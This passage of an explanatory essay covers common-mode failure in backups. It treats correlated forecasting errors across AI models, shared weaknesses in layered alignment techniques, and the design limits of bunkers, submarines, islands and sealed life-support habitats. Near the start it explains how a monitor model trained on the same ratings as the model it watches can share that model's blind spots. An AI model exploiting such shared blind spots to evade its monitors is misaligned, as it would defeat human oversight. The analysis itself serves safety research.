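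*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three competing companies, on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

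Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging a panel's forecasts, just as a shared cause limits the benefit of redundancy in the β-factor model. If n unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected squared error of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single forecast. For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, this is 47%. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, it is 85%, and even a thousand such models could not get below 77%.

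Some of this correlation may come from the questions rather than the models. When an event surprises everybody, all forecasters err in the same direction, however differently they reason. The comparison with people is therefore rough unless the people and the models answered the same questions. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

There is little reason to expect models' errors to diverge on their own as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong, so that models don't count as similar merely because both answer correctly. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. As the paper acknowledges, more accurate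 models may agree more because some wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models tend to choose them. Even so, a model that judges another's work will be more likely to miss an error that it would have made itself.

Methods for making AI safe may also share weaknesses. Developers who doubt the reliability of any single alignment technique (a way of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) often plan to combine several. Suppose a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and uses a second model, trained on similar ratings, to monitor the first. If the raters cannot recognise a certain kind of harm, both safeguards may miss it, and a third built on the same ratings would add little protection.

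Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for failures shared across a sample of alignment techniques. They argue that estimates of catastrophic risk should account for these overlaps, and that researchers should favour techniques whose failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the leading methods. Their analysis is theoretical and exploratory, and they call for experiments to establish which failures the techniques share. Until someone runs those experiments, no one can reliably estimate β for a stack of alignment techniques, and multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the risk that they all fail together.

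### Ten refuges

Suppose a government builds ten refuges to one design, and each has a 30% chance of failing in a given catastrophe. They use the same air filters, grow the same crops, run the same control software and follow the same rule about when to close the doors, so some causes of failure would disable all ten. If these shared causes account for 30% of each refuge's chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.21^10, or 9%. The first term is the chance of a shared failure. The second is the chance that all ten fail for separate reasons, which is less than one in a million, so an eleventh refuge of this design would be a waste of money.

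If the ten refuges instead differ in site, equipment, food and organization, and β falls to 2%, the chance that all fail drops to 0.6%. If nobody outside the refuges can survive, this probability is the factor e in p = c · g · e, and the change is equivalent to halving e nearly four times. Two of the different refuges would do about as well as ten identical ones, with a 9.2% chance that both fail. With three, the chance that all fail would be 3.1%.

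These numbers are invented, and they leave out the advantages of a standard design, which is cheaper, has interchangeable parts, and lets crews learn from one another's mistakes. Ten experimental designs might well fail more often individually. But even if each had a 60% chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten refuges would be about 1.7%, still far below 9%. A government that must use one design could open the refuges some years apart, as CrowdStrike now staggers its updates, so that a slow fault shows up in the oldest while there is time to fix the others. Identical backup copies of a digital mind, one that runs on a computer, would also be vulnerable to common-mode failure because they would all have the same flaws.

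The value of β also depends on the catastrophe. Ten farms growing different crops on ten different islands may share few causes of failure in a pandemic, but all of them would lose their harvests if dust blocked the sunlight. Underground shelters with stored food could outlast the dust, but disease could reach all of them if their occupants came from the same infected city. Designers therefore have to consider each danger separately and ask what could stop every refuge at once. If a hostile actor were searching for survivors, the search itself would be the shared cause of failure, and using different filters and crops would do little to lower β.

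## Shelters, islands and submarines as refuges

Beckstead writes that building a refuge is a bet on three conditions: a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone. If any condition fails, there is no special reason to build the refuge. The last two conditions determine how much a refuge can lower e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If 10 in every 100 global catastrophes would end in extinction, and a refuge would prevent extinction in one of those 10, building it would lower e from 0.1 to 0.09.

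### Six kinds of catastrophe

For each catastrophe that earlier writers had proposed, Beckstead asked whether people in a refuge could both survive and be needed. He did not estimate how likely each catastrophe was.

| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Alien invasion, runaway AI | Nothing, because its occupants die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing essential, because enough people survive elsewhere |
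| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, because the damage outlasts the stay |
| Sole survivors of intense destruction | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Save humanity, but the case is improbable |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, nuclear winter | Keep a few people fed in isolation |
| Social collapse | Very severe pandemic, great war | Keep a well-equipped group together |

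Hanson included earthquakes among the disasters in which a refuge might help, assuming that earthquake sizes follow a power law. Beckstead replies that rock breaks before enough pressure can build up to cause a global catastrophe. The limit seems to be not far above the strength of the 1960 earthquake in Chile, which was nowhere near that scale.

A refuge would matter most if its occupants were the only people left alive. Beckstead found only two proposed catastrophes in which this is conceivable. One is the use of cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons with a casing that the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt. This cobalt has a half-life of 5.26 years, so about 88% of the radioactivity would remain after a year, by which time most existing shelters would have run out of food. An underground refuge with supplies for decades might outlast the radiation. But according to the public record,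 nobody has built a cobalt bomb, and the fallout would probably not spread evenly enough to kill everyone outside.

The other is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. To succeed, the attacker would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Beckstead thinks it more plausible that some people outside refuges would survive, but only those inside could rebuild an advanced society. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that such a society might never have arisen without particular European practices in science and industry. If he is right, isolated hunter-gatherers could survive for a very long time without ever developing industry. People who had brought those practices into a refuge would have a better chance of rebuilding, though they could still fail.

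In a global food crisis, a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the grain, livestock and fish remaining outside. They could still matter if people outside shared their food too widely for anyone to survive. Suppose 1,000 people have enough food to keep 100 of them alive through ten bad years. If they share it equally, it runs out after one year and everyone starves. A secret, isolated refuge could keep its food for the few people it was meant to feed. Beckstead points out that an armed gang holding a grain elevator, or a remote survivalist community, could do the same.

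After a social collapse, the refuge's advantage would be coordination. It would already have people, food, tools and skills in one place, whereas scattered survivors might struggle to find one another and agree on a plan. Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive, which today would mean at least 800,000 people, so a refuge of 150 would hold a negligible share of survivors. Many farmers and hunters outside would have the same skills, and most houses, roads, farms and mines would remain. He considers isolation and coordination the most promising benefits of refuges.

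### What already exists

At least nine countries, including the United States, Russia and France, have bunkers meant to keep a government working through a war. Beckstead doubts that officials would have time to reach them after a missile warning. Some may also hold the wrong mix of people for repopulation; Mount Weather, one of the American bunkers, was at first all-male.

Switzerland has gone furthest in protecting ordinary citizens. According to a 1986 civil defence manual, it had blast shelters for more than 85% of its people. Beckstead collected reports that by 2011 it had some 300,000 shelters, with places for the whole population of 7.6 million and about a million more, and enough food and basic fuel for four and a half months. A 1978 law required every new home to have a fallout shelter unless the owner paid a fee, and people building single-family houses usually paid. Finland and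 Sweden also have civil defence shelters for a large part of their populations.

Unlike a refuge, these systems are meant to protect as many people as possible during an attack and the worst of the fallout. Four and a half months of food would not last through several years of failed harvests. Jebari expects such shelters to be very useful in a limited nuclear war but not to improve humanity's chances of surviving an extinction event. They could still make a specialized refuge less necessary, because if several million Swiss people survived a war in their shelters, a refuge of 150 people would add little.

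Submarine crews and uncontacted peoples are isolated, but for very different lengths of time. An American nuclear submarine usually carries over 100 people and can stay submerged for more than 90 days. Uncontacted peoples know how to live without industry and meet few outsiders who could infect them, but they lack resistance to common diseases. Beckstead finds it very doubtful that people in a refuge would be the only survivors, and somewhat doubtful that they would be crucial after a food crisis or a collapse. He suspects that money would do more good if spent on biosecurity, nuclear security or tests of emergency food production, but calls this a conjecture.

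He also considered only one catastrophe at a time, because several independent ones are very unlikely to coincide. But catastrophes may not be independent. A war could cut off food supplies and release a pathogen from a laboratory. Isolated peoples might escape the disease and then starve, while people in a well-stocked refuge could survive both.

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green (2018) argue that the probability of a catastrophe drops quickly as its severity rises, which makes it more likely that a refuge could withstand whatever happens. They therefore reject the claim that too few catastrophes fall between underkill, where people survive without a refuge, and overkill, where even the refuge fails. If each further step in severity is ten times less likely to be exceeded than the last, a refuge that can withstand one step more than people outside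 can saves humanity in 90% of the cases that would otherwise have killed everyone. If each step is only 10% less likely to be exceeded, the refuge saves humanity in 10% of those cases.

But Turchin and Green's reply assumes that catastrophes vary along a single scale of severity, so that a stronger shelter can always survive a slightly worse one. Beckstead's overkill cases include hostile forces that could seek out survivors, and thicker walls may not help against them. The reply works better for dust, fallout and disease.

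### A permanently occupied underground refuge

Jebari wanted a refuge that could withstand a deadly airborne pathogen that people can pass on long before they fall ill. About 150 people would live in it at any time, a number he takes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who proposed it as the limit on how many stable relationships one person can maintain. The state would draft adults of fertile age at random, much as American courts select jurors, and replace them every year or so. Newcomers would first spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. A small permanent staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would run the refuge. A store of frozen embryos would add genetic variety.

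The refuge would be underground, perhaps in an old mine or an unused military shelter. It would need supplies for at least a few decades and would grow some of its own food. Diesel generators could not run for that long, so Jebari proposed a small nuclear reactor, such as a Toshiba design meant to work for 30 years without refuelling. A remote site would be safer from bombs, looters and infection, but people who leave the refuge would need fertile soil, surface water and a mild climate, which are seldom found together far from a city.

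The occupants would also have to decide when to open the door. Outsiders might try to force their way in, and occupants might want to go out and look for their families. Jebari suggested letting the occupants seal the refuge from inside. A signal such as a crash in world share prices could lock it for a time, or the door could open only after a majority vote. He admitted that nobody knows enough about how people behave in such conditions to be confident in any of these rules, and hoped to learn from the first crews.

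The yearly change of crew creates two weaknesses. Jebari wanted the location to be a state secret, but after ten years about 1,500 former occupants would know it. New crew members could also bring in the pathogen the refuge is meant to keep out. If the whole crew changes on one day each year, a pathogen that spreads unnoticed for six months has an even chance of circulating on that day, and a few weeks of quarantine might not reveal it. Two refuges that changed their crews half a year apart would be much safer, because a pathogen that stayed hidden for less than six months could enter only one.

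Jebari roughly gauged the refuge's cost by comparing it with the American Ohio-class submarine, which has a nuclear reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. He argued that even if the refuge cost ten times as much, it would be far cheaper than a settlement on the Moon. This comparison is not an engineering estimate, and it leaves out decades of running costs.

### Independence from the surface

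Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, set a stricter standard. They call a refuge surface-independent if it is completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. Isolation protects the occupants from the catastrophe and from dangerous survivors. The refuge should also be secret, self-sufficient, always occupied, pleasant enough that people want to live there, and accessible to people who are not already inside. The occupants need a way to monitor the outside world so that they know when to leave. Some of these qualities conflict. For example, a secret refuge is harder for people outside to reach.

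Food is hard to provide without using the surface. Stockpiles take up much of the space. Growing plants for food would also clean the air, but it may make the refuge less independent of the surface. Baum and colleagues therefore considered chemical synthesis, which uses less energy but may produce less pleasant food.

Nearly all the electricity that people use underground turns into heat, which they would have to remove to keep the refuge from overheating. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in energy at an average rate of about 97 watts. If lamps and crops together turned 1% of the electricity into food energy, feeding 150 people would take about 1.5 megawatts. To remove the heat, Baum and colleagues suggest running networks of pipes into the surrounding rock or groundwater, or building the refuge in a glacier. Sending the heat up to the surface is another option, but it would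 make the refuge less isolated.

Deeper underground refuges are harder to cool. Turchin and Green note in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* that rock temperature rises by about 25°C per kilometre of depth. At one kilometre the rock may already be at 40°C or more, so pipes run through it would carry little heat away from the refuge unless the refuge were even hotter or had powerful cooling machinery.

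### Nuclear submarines

A submarine does not have this problem, because cold water surrounds it. Its reactor also supplies the power to make oxygen and fresh water from seawater. Turchin and Green propose using Ohio-class submarines, which the US Navy built to survive a nuclear war and fire missiles afterwards. They estimate that one could stay submerged for three to six months and run for 15 to 20 years without refuelling, though its performance is secret. The table gives their rough estimates for several options.

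| Option | People | Time independent of the surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | About 1,000 in ten submarines | 3–4 months | None |
| Military submarines with an added survival mission | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One old submarine converted into a refuge | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
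| A fleet of about ten such submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |

These prices are very uncertain. Ten new submarines at $2 billion each would cost $20 billion, a fifth of what Turchin and Green allow for the fleet. Their figures for endurance also vary. They think an Ohio-class submarine could hold five years of supplies, yet they expect a converted one to be independent of the surface for only six months.

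Giving navy submarines an added survival mission looks like the best value. Navies would recruit more women, put seeds, books and tools on board, and train crews to start again after a catastrophe. Turchin and Green estimate that if women made up half of most crews, this could create 20 to 60 refuges at minor extra cost. When they wrote, the US Navy had only recently admitted women to submarines, and a typical crew at sea could not have founded a lasting population.

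But these submarines would still be weapons, and in a nuclear war they would have orders to follow and enemies trying to sink them. A converted submarine could avoid this by carrying no weapons. Turchin and Green would paint it yellow, give it an international crew and perhaps have it sail under the United Nations flag. It could broadcast a signal to distinguish itself from military submarines, and switch the signal off if hiding became more important.

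Either kind of submarine must eventually surface and put its crew ashore, so it is better suited to a short, intense catastrophe than to one that leaves the land uninhabitable for decades. Turchin and Green suggest giving each refuge submarine its own "port island", with docks, stores and fertile ground.

### Islands

A remote island supports people for much longer than a submarine can, but offers little protection from an intense disaster. Diseases that spread between people can reach it only if someone arrives. Turchin and Green note in their paper on islands that New Caledonia and American Samoa kept out the influenza pandemic in 1918 by quarantine and had no deaths from it.

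They look for islands that are far from shipping routes and have a harbour but no airport, fertile land, a source of energy and high ground for escaping a tsunami. They think a population of 100 to 1,000 is best, since fewer people risk inbreeding and many more would be hard to quarantine. An island can still fail in ways that an inland bunker would not. Migratory birds may bring influenza, ships with infected people may drift in, and many islands are volcanic.

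Turchin and Green compare 15 islands and consider Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, one of the most suitable. It is about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and ships need 28 days for the round trip. It has fresh water, edible plants, some 3,000 sheep and mountains more than 1,000 metres high. But its only residents are about 45 people at a scientific station, far fewer than the minimum Turchin and Green recommend. It also has no large trees, so survivors without stored materials could not build ships and might never leave.

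Large islands could do more to rebuild civilization. Turchin and Green think that New Zealand could sustain roughly mid-20th-century technology on its own and repopulate the world within several centuries. Because scavenging is easier than restarting production, survivors on the continents might live off what remained and forget how to make things. An island with universities, natural resources and a working government could avoid this. However, New Zealand has many airports and weak air defences, so keeping infected refugees out might require blocking the runways.

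Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, propose ranking island nations so that governments can direct preparations and investment to the few most suitable ones. They demonstrate the method on 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people each. They call the article conceptual and its data illustrative, so the ranking is only a starting point for choosing refuges. In a later paper, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, they report that islands did relatively well against Covid-19 but that even the best candidates have persistent weaknesses. They add that preparations by Australia and New Zealand in particular might also give some protection against a nuclear winter.

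Boyd examined that danger in a further study, starting with which islands could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter. According to the Jerusalem Post, the study predicts pockets of survivors in New Zealand, Australia, the Solomon Islands, Iceland and Vanuatu, among other places. But a country that can feed itself may still lack the industry to replace imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could help keep the species alive, while Australia and New Zealand have a better chance of also meeting Beckstead's third condition. Even New Zealand may not be ready, though. In 2023 Boyd said he and his colleagues knew of no national plan for such a catastrophe and did not know whether anyone had considered rationing priorities.

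### China and Western Australia during Covid-19

Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams used the Covid-19 pandemic to study whether whole societies could act as refuges. They looked at China and the state of Western Australia, where very few people caught the virus during the first two years. A summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute explains why they chose these cases. Earlier work had concentrated on island nations, but China has long, heavily populated land borders, and a sparsely populated desert connects Western Australia to the rest of Australia. China is also authoritarian and collectivist, whereas Western Australia is democratic and individualist.

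Baum and Adams found that the two places shared centralized political power, the ability to isolate themselves, and a strong motivation to keep the virus out. Residents could live fairly normally with little risk of infection, and could have formed a surviving population if the pandemic had been overwhelmingly deadly elsewhere. A pandemic refuge therefore does not need an ocean around it. But these are only two cases, both chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show how often the same features would be enough.

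Neither refuge lasted. While the paper was under review, Western Australia chose to open its borders, and China was struggling to contain the more contagious Omicron variant. China gave up its zero-Covid policy in December 2022 because the virus had become too hard to control with restrictions the government would accept. A much deadlier disease would give governments a stronger reason to keep their borders closed, but if it spread as easily as Omicron, it could still get in.

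The experience also provides little evidence about surviving the collapse of the outside world. GCRI notes that Covid-19 does not meet most published definitions of a global catastrophe. Factories and ports elsewhere kept working, and both China and Western Australia went on trading. If a catastrophe had destroyed their trading partners, they would have had to replace their imports while keeping the pathogen out.

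## Sealed habitats that regenerate air, water and food

A refuge that can't take in anything from outside must store its air, water and food or regenerate them from waste. Space agencies face the same problem and have measured what a person needs. A NASA (2018) reference document for life-support designers gives these daily amounts for an 82-kilogram astronaut.

| Goes in | kg per day | Comes out | kg per day |
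|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.82 | Carbon dioxide | 1.04 |
| Food, including the water in it | 1.51 | Water in breath and sweat | 1.90 |
| Water for drinking and preparing food | 2.50 | Water in urine | 1.62 |
| | | Water in faeces and small losses | 0.11 |
| | | Solids in urine, sweat and faeces | 0.11 |
| Total | 4.83 | Total | 4.78 |

Total intake and output nearly match, because an adult whose weight is steady gives back everything taken in. The body releases more water than it takes in, because it makes some by burning food. Needs vary from person to person. In NASA's model, daily oxygen use ranges from 0.62 kilograms for a small astronaut to 1.13 kilograms for a large and very fit one.

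These amounts exclude water for washing. The National Space Society's *REGENERATIVE LIFE SUPPORT* lists NASA's 1990 design figures for a space station, which allowed 31 kilograms per person per day. About 25 kilograms of that was water for washing people, clothes and dishes.

### How plants, microbes and machines close the loops

Plants use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar and oxygen, and people who eat the plants turn these back into carbon dioxide and water. A farm that fed the whole crew could therefore also renew all their air, if the carbon in straw, peel and sewage went back into the air too. The crew would have to burn this waste or let microbes rot it, both of which use up oxygen. Doing this too fast would leave the crew short of oxygen, while doing it too slowly would leave the plants short of carbon dioxide.

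Plants also need nitrogen, which people excrete mostly in urine. *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space* describes several ways of returning it. In BIOS-3, a Soviet habitat, operators mixed raw urine into the liquid that fed the crops. In Biosphere 2, a glass-roofed habitat in Arizona, urine went into an artificial marsh. Engineers at Japan's Closed Ecological Experiment Facility burned urine, faeces and crop waste to recover carbon dioxide for the plants.

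The European Space Agency's MELiSSA programme recycles waste in a series of tanks, modelled on the way a lake does it. Bacteria in the first tanks break down the waste and release ammonia, which other bacteria turn into nitrate. Algae and crops take up the nitrate as they grow, producing food and oxygen. Using separate tanks lets operators measure and control each stage. But the programme's pilot plant in Barcelona has used rats in place of a crew, so it cannot yet show how long the system would support people.

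The International Space Station recycles air and water with machines and imports nearly all its food. Ewert and Stromgren (2019), in *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions*, work through the balance of a similar system. An electric current splits about 1 kilogram of water to give one astronaut 0.89 kilograms of oxygen for the day. The hydrogen left over then reacts with carbon dioxide from the cabin:

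4 H₂ + CO₂ → 2 H₂O + CH₄

The hydrogen is enough to react with little more than half of the carbon dioxide. The reaction gives back 0.47 kilograms of water, and the station vents the methane and the remaining carbon dioxide into space. Making oxygen therefore uses a net half a kilogram or so of water per person per day.

Other machines condense moisture from the cabin air and distil urine. NASA reports that the station used to recover 93 to 94% of its water and reached 98% with a device that dries the brine left over from distillation. The crew still needs deliveries. In Ewert and Stromgren's calculation, which predates the brine device, the machines return 5.33 kilograms of water per person per day and the crew needs 5.03. Part of this surplus arrives from Earth in moist food and wet wipes. Leaks, experiments and spacewalks use up the rest, and more water is lost whenever a machine is down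 for maintenance.

### Closure and the last few per cent

Closure is the share of air, water and food that a sealed habitat regenerates from its own waste. If a person uses m kilograms a day and closure is c, the stores must supply m · (1 − c) kilograms a day. Over ten years, one person would need:

| Daily use | No recycling | 90% closure | 98% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.83 kg, without washing | 17.6 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes | 0.35 tonnes |
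| 31 kg, with washing | 113 tonnes | 11.3 tonnes | 2.3 tonnes |

The 150 people in Jebari's proposed underground refuge would need about 1,700 tonnes of stores for ten years, including water for washing, at 90% closure and 340 tonnes at 98%. The stores shrink by four fifths because the share that the habitat fails to recycle falls from 10% to 2%. Stores that would last one year without recycling would last ten years at 90% closure and fifty years at 98%. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a simulated system of crops, silkworms and machines with 99.4% closure, at which the same stores would last more than 160 years.

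A habitat can have a high closure figure and still depend entirely on stored food. The 1990 design figures include only 0.62 kilograms of dry food a day, or 2% of the 31-kilogram total. A habitat that recycled all its air and water but grew no food would therefore be 98% closed by mass, yet its crew would starve once its stored food ran out. Including more washing water in the calculation would raise the percentage without producing any more food. Comparing two habitats therefore requires separate figures for air, water and food.

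### Krasnoyarsk, Arizona and Beijing

Soviet researchers in Krasnoyarsk began with algae and plants that renewed one person's air, then added food crops in BIOS-3, an underground steel structure for three people. It measured 14 by 9 metres and had a volume of 315 cubic metres. Its longest run lasted 180 days, in 1972 and 1973. The system renewed nearly all of the crew's air and most of their water. But the crew still ate a good deal of stored food, and they dried and kept most of their solid waste instead of recycling it.

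*Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (Allen and Nelson, 1999) explains that the designers of Biosphere 2 drew on this work but built on a far larger scale. Eight people lived for two years under 1.27 hectares of glass, with a farm, a rainforest, a savannah and a small ocean. The farm grew most of their food, but they were hungry for much of the first year and lost weight.

The oxygen in their air also fell steadily, from 21% to 14% in 16 months. That was low enough to make the crew ill, and in January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen from outside. Soil microbes seemed the likely cause, since the builders had filled the habitat with rich soil and the glass and frame let in only about 45% of the sunlight. But microbes give off roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use. Hindustan Times' *In 1991, eight people entered Arizona’s Biosphere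 2* retells how Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues searched for the missing gas. Carbon dioxide accounted for only about two percentage points of the air, even after they added what a chemical scrubber had removed.

The concrete walls had absorbed the rest. Concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate. Severinghaus and colleagues took 12 samples of concrete from inside the building and four from outside, and found that the reaction had gone about ten times deeper in the inside samples. They estimated that the concrete had absorbed 750 kilomoles of carbon dioxide, or 33 tonnes, give or take a third. Respiration was about twice as fast as photosynthesis. Hawkins (2023), who develops a computer model of the habitat, points out that it took both the soil and the concrete to produce the puzzle. The soil used up the oxygen, and the concrete locked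 it away in a form that plants could not use and masked the rise in carbon dioxide that is the usual warning sign.

According to Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry*, more than a third of the species died out, including most of the vertebrates and all the pollinating insects. Morning glory vines smothered some food crops, plant diseases destroyed others, and cockroaches and ants thrived. Nitrous oxide also built up to a level that could have harmed the crew's brains by interfering with vitamin B12. A refuge would not need a rainforest, but if it lost its pollinators, people would have to pollinate some crops by hand for them to set seed.

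Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, is much smaller and more tightly controlled. In one run, three people lived there for 105 days with 69 square metres of crops. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, published in 2026, reports that carbon dioxide ranged from 500 to 5,000 parts per million and took 60 days to settle below 1,000. The plants could not absorb carbon dioxide as fast as three men produced it, but they could for a crew of one man and two women.

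A longer run, begun in May 2017, lasted 370 days. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* gives the habitat's area as 160 square metres and its volume as 500 cubic metres. Two groups, each of two women and two men, took turns inside for 60, 200 and 110 days. They grew more than 35 kinds of crop, according to *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment*, and also had a room for rearing insects. The operators put the habitat's closure at about 98%. This is the best result so far for a habitat that grows food, but no one stayed for more than 200 days at a stretch, and technicians outside could have opened the door at any time.

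*Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* (2025) traces part of this success to published NASA plans for BIO-Plex, a large test habitat that NASA cancelled. American work with people and plants has since resumed on a small scale. In October 2025, Mattias Beach spent two weeks in a sealed habitat on the grounds of Biosphere 2. He shared it with 144 dwarf pea plants for the first week, harvested them on the eighth day and stayed on without them, according to Hindustan Times' *In 2025, an Arizona researcher spent two weeks in Biosphere 2*. The difference in carbon dioxide between the two weeks would indicate how much the peas absorbed. The team plans to test 22 crops this way so that designers can work out how many square meters of each a crew needs. The habitat measures 1,200 square feet (about 110 square meters), and its first crew of four stayed for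 six days in 2023, according to Kelley's *Crew Completes First Mission in Pressurized Habitat at Biosphere 2*.

### Why small sealed systems are unstable

The air in a small habitat provides little buffer against disruption. At 1,000 parts per million, the 500 cubic metres of air in Lunar Palace 1 contain about 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which four people breathe out in five hours. If the plants stopped photosynthesising, the level would rise by about 4,600 parts per million a day from the crew's breath alone, and oxygen would fall by half a percentage point a day. The Earth's atmosphere holds as much carbon dioxide as plants take up in several years. In a small habitat, a failed harvest or a broken lamp can become an emergency within days.

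More air slows these changes but does not stop them. Biosphere 2 held nearly 200,000 cubic metres of air, so eight people breathing would have lowered oxygen by less than 30 parts per million a day, even without plants. Oxygen actually fell by an average of 140 parts per million a day, because the soil used far more than the crew did. The large volume gave the managers 16 months to find out what was wrong, whereas the crew of a small cabin might have two weeks.

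Slow faults are also easy to miss in a habitat that leaks. Biosphere 2 exchanged less than 10% of its air with the outside in a year. If outside air had instead replaced 1% of its atmosphere every day, it would have made up 1% of any oxygen shortfall daily. Once the shortfall reached 1.4 percentage points, the leak would have supplied 140 parts per million of oxygen a day, matching the habitat's losses. Oxygen would have settled near 19.6%, and perhaps nobody would have looked for a fault. A habitat can therefore pass a long test partly because it leaks, then fail when a crew has to seal it.

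Operators can make up for small reserves by adjusting the system quickly. In NASA tests between 1995 and 1997, a wheat crop renewed one person's air for 15 days. *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization* reports that the researchers could control the rate of renewal by changing the light and the supply of carbon dioxide. Machines can take over temporarily if the crops fail. Growing crops in separate rooms helps protect against disease, unless the crew's clothes or shared air and water carry it between rooms, a common-mode failure.

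### What isolation studies add

Some well-known long stays in sealed habitats did not test regeneration. *Defining the resilience of the human salivary microbiota* describes Mars-500, in which six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011, on diets the organizers supplied. NASA's CHAPEA missions keep four people in a 158-square-metre simulated Mars base in Houston. Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) reports the second crew's exit. The crew grew some crops, but NASA designed the mission to study how people cope with isolation, scarce resources, broken equipment and a 22-minute communication delay.

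These studies show that small, carefully chosen groups can stay together and keep working for more than a year. Biosphere 2's crew completed their two years, although they split into two hostile factions. But everyone in these groups knew when they would leave, could have left early, and had families who were safe. People in a refuge might have none of these advantages. Jebari's plan to choose occupants by lottery would also rule out careful selection.

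### What else runs out

Food, water and air depend on equipment that wears out. The space station's brine dryer, for example, needs replacement filters and brine bladders. *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* reports three years of operation for a device built as a one-year demonstration. That is encouraging, but cargo ships can bring it parts, while a sealed refuge would have to store them all in advance.

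Suppose a pump fails at random about once every five years. A refuge would need two replacements over ten years on average, and with six spares it would have only about a 0.5% chance of running out. But if the refuge depended on 1,000 different parts that failed equally often, with six spares of each, it would run out of four or five kinds on average. Designers can reduce the danger by using the same few pumps, valves and circuit boards everywhere, though this increases the risk that one fault will affect them all. A workshop could make simple parts, but it could not make computer chips, sensors or the lamps that a farm needs.

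Medicines lose strength with age, and a crew of 150 could not manufacture most of them. Crew time is also limited. NASA estimates that an astronaut on a planet's surface has about 70 hours a week for work, meals and maintenance, and warns that growing food could easily take up a substantial part of that time. In a crew of four, one member's long illness would remove a quarter of the labour.

This equipment also needs power. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* reports that Biosphere 2 used an average of 700 kilowatts of electricity and 1,500 at its peak. The average was nearly 90 kilowatts per person, even though the sun lit the crops. Much of that went into maintaining an ocean and a rainforest, so a plainer habitat would need less. But an underground farm would need lamps, and a long power cut would stop its crops from growing and shut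 down its pumps and air machines at the same time.

### How long a sealed refuge could last

The longest successful run of a habitat that regenerated its air and water and grew its food lasted about a year and supported four people at a time. Biosphere 2 lasted two years only because its managers could add oxygen. Nobody has run such a habitat for five or ten years without outside help, so a claim that one could support people for decades is an extrapolation.

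A refuge on Earth, however, does not have to rely on a farm. Spacecraft designers try to recycle a large share of their supplies because every kilogram is expensive to launch, while a refuge in an old mine can hold large stores. Dry food for 150 people over ten years would weigh about 340 tonnes. If machines recovered 98% of the water and made oxygen as the space station does, replacing the losses would take roughly 600 tonnes of water, enough to fill a cubic tank 8.5 metres on each side. These amounts are far too heavy for a mission to Mars but modest for a large underground site. Crops could then provide vitamins and variety, and the stored food would prevent starvation if they failed.

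With such stores, duplicate machines and a large stock of parts, ten years looks feasible, though no one has tested it. Beyond that, the main limits are likely to be ageing food, medicines, electronics and the power source. Jebari's reactor was meant to work for 30 years, but sealed habitats have given no evidence that everything else would last as long. Before relying on a refuge for even ten years, its builders should seal a full crew inside for several years, with no deliveries and no outside air leaking in.

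## Settlements beyond Earth as a backup

Even a well-stocked refuge in an old mine is still on Earth. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, has argued for more than a decade that people should also settle another planet, so that some would survive a disaster on Earth. SpaceX made the same case to investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The company writes that it does not want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs, that living on a single planet exposes humanity to threats nobody can predict or control, and that moving beyond it would ensure "species-level redundancy".

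In the β-factor model, a second planet is a second unit. How much safety it adds depends on how many disasters on Earth would also kill the settlers. While the settlers depend on supplies from Earth, anything that permanently stopped launches would kill them.

### Moon and Mars plans in late 2026

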